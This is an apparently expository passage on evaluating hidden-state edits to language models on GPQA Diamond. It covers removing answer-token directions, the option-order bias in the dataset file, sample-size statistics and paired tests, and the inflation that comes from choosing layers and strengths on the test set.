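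The Jacobian-lens experiments published so far don't fill the gap. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* removed the directions of answer words, not option letters. After the removal, Ouro kept only 19% of its correct answers and Huginn kept none, while the Qwen model kept far more. Ouro and Huginn both run the same layers several times. Davide and Collovà removed the directions of false answers from 25 prompts, and the 95% interval for the share of answers corrected was 27% to 63%.

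*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the lens only to interpret directions, ranking vocabulary tokens by how strongly their lens vectors overlap with a direction. Doing the same before a GPQA test would take little compute and would check the direction. If a direction separates A from B, one letter should rank near the top and the other near the bottom.

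### Removing the answer token's direction

The closest result is in an appendix to a paper on written reasoning. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied when models settle on an answer while they are still writing out their reasoning. They measured this by the probability of the correct answer's token in the hidden states. To test whether this signal affects the answer, they took the token's row of the output matrix, scaled it to unit length, and removed that direction $\hat d$ from the hidden state at the final token:

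$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

The model then wrote a new response of up to 256 tokens. Li and colleagues made this edit at four depths in Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, and in versions of both that DeepSeek had trained to reason like its R1 model. They used 60 GPQA Diamond questions for each 7B model and 20 for each 32B model. The table shows the share of questions whose answer changed from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct.

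| Model | Questions | 50% depth | 75% depth | 86% depth | 93–97% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60 | 7% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| R1-trained 7B | 60 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| R1-trained 32B | 20 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The 10% is only two questions, and the 7% is only four. Even when none of 20 answers changes, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Still, the same edit changed a much larger share of answers on other benchmarks, up to 40% on the mathematics problems of MATH-500 and 55% on ProsQA, a planning test with made-up words. Li and colleagues suggest that answers to expert-level science questions may be spread out in the hidden state instead of concentrated along one direction.

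The figures could also be low because the scoring failed to recognise an answer in many responses. In another experiment in the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B got none of 40 GPQA Diamond questions right until the researchers asked it to check its reasoning, after which it scored 40%. Blind guessing would get all 40 wrong only about once in 100,000 tries, so the model had probably failed to give answers in a form that the scoring could recognise. If something similar happened in the direction-removal tests, for example because 256 tokens were too few, many questions would have counted as wrong both before and after the edit.

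Even a large effect would not have shown that removing letter bias helps, because choosing the direction requires the answer key, as it did in Davide and Collovà's experiment. Removing the correct token's direction should mostly make the correct answer less likely, so the experiment tests whether the direction matters rather than whether removing it improves the model. The published rates also combine gains and losses, so they don't give the change in accuracy. Li and colleagues report no comparison with a random direction.

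The strength of the edit makes the results harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tried strengths of $\alpha$ = 1, 3, 5 and 10, and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. The edit multiplies the component along $\hat d$ by $(1-\alpha)$, so a strength of 1 removes the component, while a strength of 10 reverses its direction and makes it nine times as large. On ProsQA, strengths of 5 and 10 sometimes made a model keep repeating fragments of the answer token. This could happen if the component was originally negative and the edit made it large and positive.

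The appendix also doesn't specify whether the token on GPQA was an option letter. It probably was, because examples elsewhere in the paper give a GPQA answer as "(B)". But a tokenizer can split "(B)" into a bracket and a letter, and if the researchers used the first token, the bracket, the direction would have been the same for all four options.

One of these examples shows how letter bias could affect the paper's main measure too. Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct letter, B, a probability of at least 0.89 through 15 steps of reasoning, while its calculation produced a value that contradicted the correct answer. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model knew the answer all along. But a model that favoured B regardless of the options would look the same, and telling the two apart would require reordering the options.

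### The correct answer comes first in the file

GPQA's source file stores the correct answer in the first answer column. If a program shows the options in that order, A is always correct, and accuracy is the share of questions on which the model answers A. A model that ignored the options and answered A 10% of the time would score 10%. An edit that evened out its letter choices would raise its score by 15 points, to 25%, without adding any knowledge. If the model had favoured A, the same edit would have lowered its score.

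The file order also spoils the estimates that the edit relies on. The correct answer is always A, so one can't compare the average hidden states for different correct letters. The overall average is misleading because it includes the full lead that A gets from being correct. Subtracting it would remove the lead that makes the model answer correctly.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 146 Diamond questions to people recruited online and kept the file order, so option 1 was always correct. The participants chose option 1 in 38.2% of 513 answers, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice datasets. Xu and colleagues conclude that the order biased the participants towards option 1, but 38.2% is also how often the participants were right, and they could have scored that without any influence from position. The comparison with the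 other datasets doesn't establish a bias either, because option 1 was not always correct there and the number of options ranged from 2 to 11. GPT-5-mini, the AI model in the study, scored 68.2% on 88 of the questions, and the file order makes it equally unclear how much of that score came from position.

Shuffling the options once per question is much better but leaves some imbalance in how often each letter is correct. With 198 questions, the number of correct answers under a given letter has a standard deviation of about 6, so a model that always answers A would score between 19% and 31% in most shuffles. Real models favor one letter less strongly, so the imbalance affects their scores less. Showing every question in four rotations removes the imbalance and requires 792 runs, which take little compute when the model only has to produce one letter.

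### How much 198 questions can show

If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 198 questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{198}} \approx 0.036$$

or about 3.6 points. The 95% interval extends about 7 points in each direction, so two separate scores of 50% and 54% say very little about which model is better.

Testing the same questions before and after an edit allows a more sensitive comparison, because questions that are right both times or wrong both times drop out. Suppose an edit corrects 14 answers and breaks 6. Accuracy rises by 8 questions, or 4 points. If the edit made no difference to accuracy, each of the 20 changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, as with a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

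$$p = 2\sum_{k=14}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.12$$

This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test. A result like this would turn up about one time in eight without any real effect, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. The same 4-point gain can be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many answers changed:

| Answers corrected | Answers broken | Change in accuracy (points) | p |
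|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | +4 | 0.008 |
| 14 | 6 | +4 | 0.12 |
| 34 | 26 | +4 | 0.37 |

An evaluation that reports only accuracy before and after the edit does not give readers enough information to judge the gain. This matters particularly for letter edits, because subtracting a fixed offset tends to change some close answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

Suppose an edit corrects 7% of all answers and turns another 3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 4 points. A test would need about 470 questions, slightly more than all of GPQA, to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level. On Diamond alone, such an edit would fail to reach significance more often than not, so a non-significant result there is not good evidence that an edit doesn't work.

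Running each question in four rotations improves precision, but by less than it would if the runs were independent. Treating the 792 runs as separate questions would reduce the standard error to 1.8 points, which is too small, because a model that lacks the physics needed for a question lacks it in all four orders. The right approach is to average each question's results over its four rotations, before and after the edit, and then test the 198 differences. One simple test flips the sign of each difference at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

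### Choosing the layer and strength on the test set

All these calculations assume that the experimenter tested one edit. Picking the best of many layers and strengths by its score on Diamond inflates the gain. Suppose the edit has no real effect, and every setting changes 20 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, with equal chances. If the settings were independent of one another, the best one would on average show these gains:

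| Settings tried | Average gain of the best setting (points) | Chance that at least one shows 15 or more gains out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 4 | 2.3 | 8% |
| 20 | 4.2 | 34% |
| 160 | 5.9 | 96% |

Fifteen gains and five losses would give p ≈ 0.04 in the paired test. With 160 settings, a useless edit would almost always produce at least one "significant" improvement. Real settings are not independent, so the true inflation is smaller than in the table, but no simple formula gives the difference.

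Li and colleagues ran a small search of this kind, picking the strength with the largest effect from four. They acknowledge that this may overstate the effect of any single setting. This makes the GPQA Diamond result more striking, because few answers changed even at the strengths that most affected the answer's probability.

The best remedy is to choose the settings on different questions from those used to test the edit. For example, Park and colleagues used a validation set to choose the layer for their probes. Among the layers where the prediction probe matched the model's choice more than 85% of the time, they took the one where the knowledge probe was most accurate. With GPQA, one could use the 250 questions outside Diamond to estimate the letter directions and choose the settings, and then test a single edit on Diamond. The best settings might differ somewhat between the two sets,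 because experts agreed less often on the questions outside Diamond or non-experts found them easier.

Another option is to split the test set. *GGSS* (2026), which edits hidden states to reduce social bias in models that read both images and text, divides its test cases in half, chooses the edit strength on one half, measures the effect on the other, and then swaps them. In one model, the two halves led to very different strengths, 1.0 and 0.25, but bias fell by about 50% in both tests, so the benefit did not come from the search. On Diamond, each half would have only 99 questions and a standard error of about 5 points. The expected gains from a letter edit are smaller than that, so the choice of settings would mostly reflect noise.

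Someone who has already searched on Diamond can still estimate how much the search contributed to the gain. They can repeat the whole search several times, each time shuffling the letter offsets among the letters, and record the best gain from each shuffle. If the real edit's best gain is 4 points and the shuffled versions often reach 3 or 4, the search alone could explain the improvement.
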